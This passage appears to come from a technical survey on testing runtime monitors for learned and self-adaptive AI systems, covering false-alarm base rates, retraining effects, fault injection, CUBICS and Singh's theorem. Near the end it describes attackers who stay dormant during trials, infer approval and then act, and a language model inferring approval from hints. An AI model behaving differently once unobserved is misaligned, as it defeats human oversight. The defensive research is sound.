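Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that common detectors measure either how uncertain a classifier is or how far an image lies from the training data in the classifier's internal representation. Neither is the same as how unfamiliar the image is, and larger models and more data did not remove the mismatch.

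Test sets can also be flawed. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) reports that in one part of a standard benchmark for unfamiliar objects, the object detector found nothing in up to 59% of the images, so the monitor had no output to check. Standard baselines are mostly missing outside image analysis, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025).

### Why most alarms can be false

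Benchmarks usually contain many failures, whereas a working system may fail rarely. Let π be the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures the monitor detects, and f its false-alarm rate on good runs. The share of alarms that are real is

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

The table applies this to 100,000 runs and a monitor that detects 95% of failures, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Runs that fail | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
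|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 9% |

Nearly all of a monitor's alarms are real if half the test runs are failures. In a system that fails once in 1,000 runs, the same monitor raises more than ten false alarms for each real one. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1% for half its alarms to be real.

As a system learns to fail less often, it moves down this table. If its failure rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the share of alarms that are real drops from 49% to 9%, although the monitor has not changed. Operators may start to ignore the monitor just when they least expect a failure.

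Because failures are rare, tests also have to be large. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 good runs with no false alarms. If one run in 1,000 fails, testers would need about 100,000 runs to get 100 natural failures for measuring the detection rate. A test on good runs alone needs fewer runs and can still rule out a bad monitor, such as the forecaster's, which raised alarms in every uncorrupted run.

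### Testing a monitor on a system that changes

Guérin and colleagues warn that a monitor's scores apply only to the model and conditions in the test. If the model changes, its errors change, and so does the ideal monitor. For example, retraining could correct 80 errors that the monitor used to detect and add 20 of a kind that it misses.

| Errors per 10,000 outputs | Before retraining | After retraining |
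|---|---|---|
| Detected | 90 | 10 |
| Missed | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |

The system makes fewer than half as many errors as before, but three times as many go undetected because the monitor's detection rate has fallen from 90% to 25%. Testers therefore need to repeat the test on later versions of the system and report how the detection rate varies between them.

Replaying recorded data makes a test easy to repeat, but it doesn't show the effect of interventions. If a monitor would have stopped the learning at step 100, its later alarms in the replay are about versions of the system that would never have existed. Replay would also have missed the worst fault of the forecaster's monitor, which was that it made the filter learn faster after an alarm and so damaged the forecasts.

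Medical warnings are hard to test because they change the outcomes that testers use to judge them. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023) compares six monitoring procedures in simulations. The procedures combine three performance criteria with two kinds of data: records of normal use and data from deliberate interventions. The choice of procedure affected how well the monitoring worked. A *hold-out group*, whose treatment does not depend on the model's predictions, gives cleaner evidence, but *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that such groups are hard to arrange in medicine. The influence of predictions on outcomes can change, so *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) suggests testing for it repeatedly.

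A frozen copy of the system, which no longer learns, gives testers a fixed baseline. Suppose a monitor cuts a learner's error rate from 12% to 9%. If the frozen copy gets only 7% of the same inputs wrong, the monitor has undone only part of the harm from learning, and the operator would do better to switch learning off. If the frozen copy gets 20% wrong, conditions have become harder and learning is worthwhile. When a system's outputs affect its later inputs, the two versions cannot share one stream of inputs, so testers have to randomly assign users or machines to each version.

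### Fault injection, simulation, shadow operation and staged release

In *fault injection*, testers cause a failure on purpose. In *shadow operation*, the monitor observes real use, but its alarms trigger nothing. A *staged release* first lets the monitor intervene for a small share of users or machines.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Detection rate and delay for chosen faults, however rare | How often they occur, and whether the monitor detects faults nobody thought of |
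| Simulation | What happens after an intervention, with and without the monitor | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Shadow operation | Alarms on real inputs, without the risk of a bad intervention | What the interventions would do |
| Staged release | The effect of interventions in real use | Reliable figures for rare failures |

Fault injection is most informative when testers know how fast any monitor could react. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) uses 925 test cases and an ideal reference monitor that knows the true probabilities after each deliberate change. If the reference needs 40 steps to detect a change and a real monitor needs 60, a better design could detect it at most about 20 steps sooner. Testers of a self-adaptive system should also corrupt what it learns from, for example by adding wrong labels or putting misleading notes in an agent's memory.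 They should introduce some of these faults late in a test to expose monitors that average over the whole past.

Simulation can start before anyone has built the system. *Evaluating Architectural Safeguards for Uncertain AI Black-Box Components* (Scheerer, 2023) uses design models to predict how well self-adaptive safeguards will work, with DeltaIoT among the example systems. In two case studies, the predictions matched those of specialised simulators. This supports the method, though the simulators are also models.

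Testers can use shadow operation to measure whether an alarm comes early enough to be useful, provided they record when each failure happened. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), which studies a robot-control model, tested only how well a monitor's scores ranked recorded runs. A monitor could rank every failed run above every successful one and still warn too late. The paper says that a test for real use must set the alarm threshold on separate data and measure false alarms, misses and usable warning time.

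A staged release is the only one of the four methods that shows how real people and equipment respond to the interventions. But if the system fails on average once in 1,000 runs, a stage of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of having no failures. Testers therefore need the other methods to estimate the detection rate.

### CUBICS: a separate estimate for each situation

A learned component's average performance can hide a dangerous weakness in particular situations. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) describe a way to estimate performance separately for each situation, such as rain at night, and to update the estimates during operation. The component can run in shadow mode while the evidence builds up.

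For each situation, the software counts successes r and failures s. Starting without prior knowledge, it estimates the success rate as

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2),

and gives it an uncertainty of 2 / (r + s + 2). If the system cannot tell which situation it is in, the software splits the evidence. With an 80% chance of rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

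Herd and colleagues applied this to a network that finds people in road images.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The network did badly in fog at dawn or dusk, which the overall figure of 65.3% does not show. The estimate for those conditions is based on only 22 people, and its higher uncertainty reflects this. An engineer could forbid use in such conditions or collect more images of them. CUBICS can also combine the estimates for all situations, weighting each by how often the situation occurs. This again gives 65.3%, but with about 21 times the uncertainty of simple pooling.

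When a group contains few results, assigning results to the wrong conditions can change its estimate substantially. If the software wrongly assigned 22 clear-day results to fog at dawn, 14 of them successes, the estimated success rate would rise from 25% to about 43%. Dividing conditions more finely leaves more groups with too little evidence. The test also used images already labelled by hand, so on the road the monitor would need another way to detect the people the network missed.

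CUBICS assumes that the success rate within each situation stays fixed, but any update to a self-adaptive system can change that rate. Suppose an update lowers the clear-day success rate to 40%. After the system encounters 500 more people and finds 200 of them, the estimate would still be 62%, because CUBICS gives old evidence full weight. Starting new counts for each version would correct this, but every situation would then begin with almost no evidence. Herd and colleagues leave gradual discounting of old evidence for future work.

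### When passing a trial is not enough

Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that, under four conditions, no trial, however long, can make later monitoring unnecessary.

1. An attacker can influence the system but leaves it alone during the trial, so that everything the testers observe has the same probabilities as for a clean system.
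2. The attacker can tell when the testers have approved the system.
3. Nobody inspects the system after approval or can withdraw the approval.
4. The attacker still has access afterwards.

The testers have no evidence with which to distinguish the two cases, so any test approves the compromised system as often as a clean one. Suppose a clean system passes with a probability of at least 1 − γ and then violates a rule in a share p of its tasks, while an active attack raises this share to v. Over H tasks after the trial, the expected number of extra violations is at least

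H(v − p)(1 − γ).

If p is 2%, v is 50% and γ is 5%, this is 456 extra violations in 1,000 tasks. A longer trial does not change this figure, because it only gives a more precise estimate of behaviour before the attack starts.

These conditions can hold when an outsider controls something the system reads during use, such as the responses of a tool. Approval is rarely secret, since people can see that a system is in use, and in one of Singh's experiments a language model inferred approval from unreliable hints. The proof no longer applies if the operator blocks the attacker's access, or keeps monitoring the system and can withdraw approval.

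A self-adaptive system can get worse after a trial even when no one attacks it, as the insurance office's program did. Singh's theorem does not predict such a decline, but the trial could not have ruled it out.

Singh also tested continued monitoring on a simulated banking assistant, against an attacker who knew the monitor's rule and could see its current reading. The monitor permanently stopped the assistant when violations became too frequent. Average violations over 24 planned tasks fell from 12.00 to 3.81, and the monitor raised no alarm in 48 comparison runs without an attack. However, the assistant carried out only 12.21 tasks on average. At the original rate, that many tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations, so most of the reduction came from the assistant carrying out fewer tasks.

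The monitor also has a worst-case guarantee. With a reference rate of 16.8% and a 5% limit on false alarms, violations can exceed the number expected at the reference rate by at most about 22 over 100 tasks and about 260 over 10,000. The guarantee is therefore weak over short periods and proportionally much stronger over long ones. It requires a trusted record of whether each task ended in a violation, which is unavailable for an image classifier running without labels.
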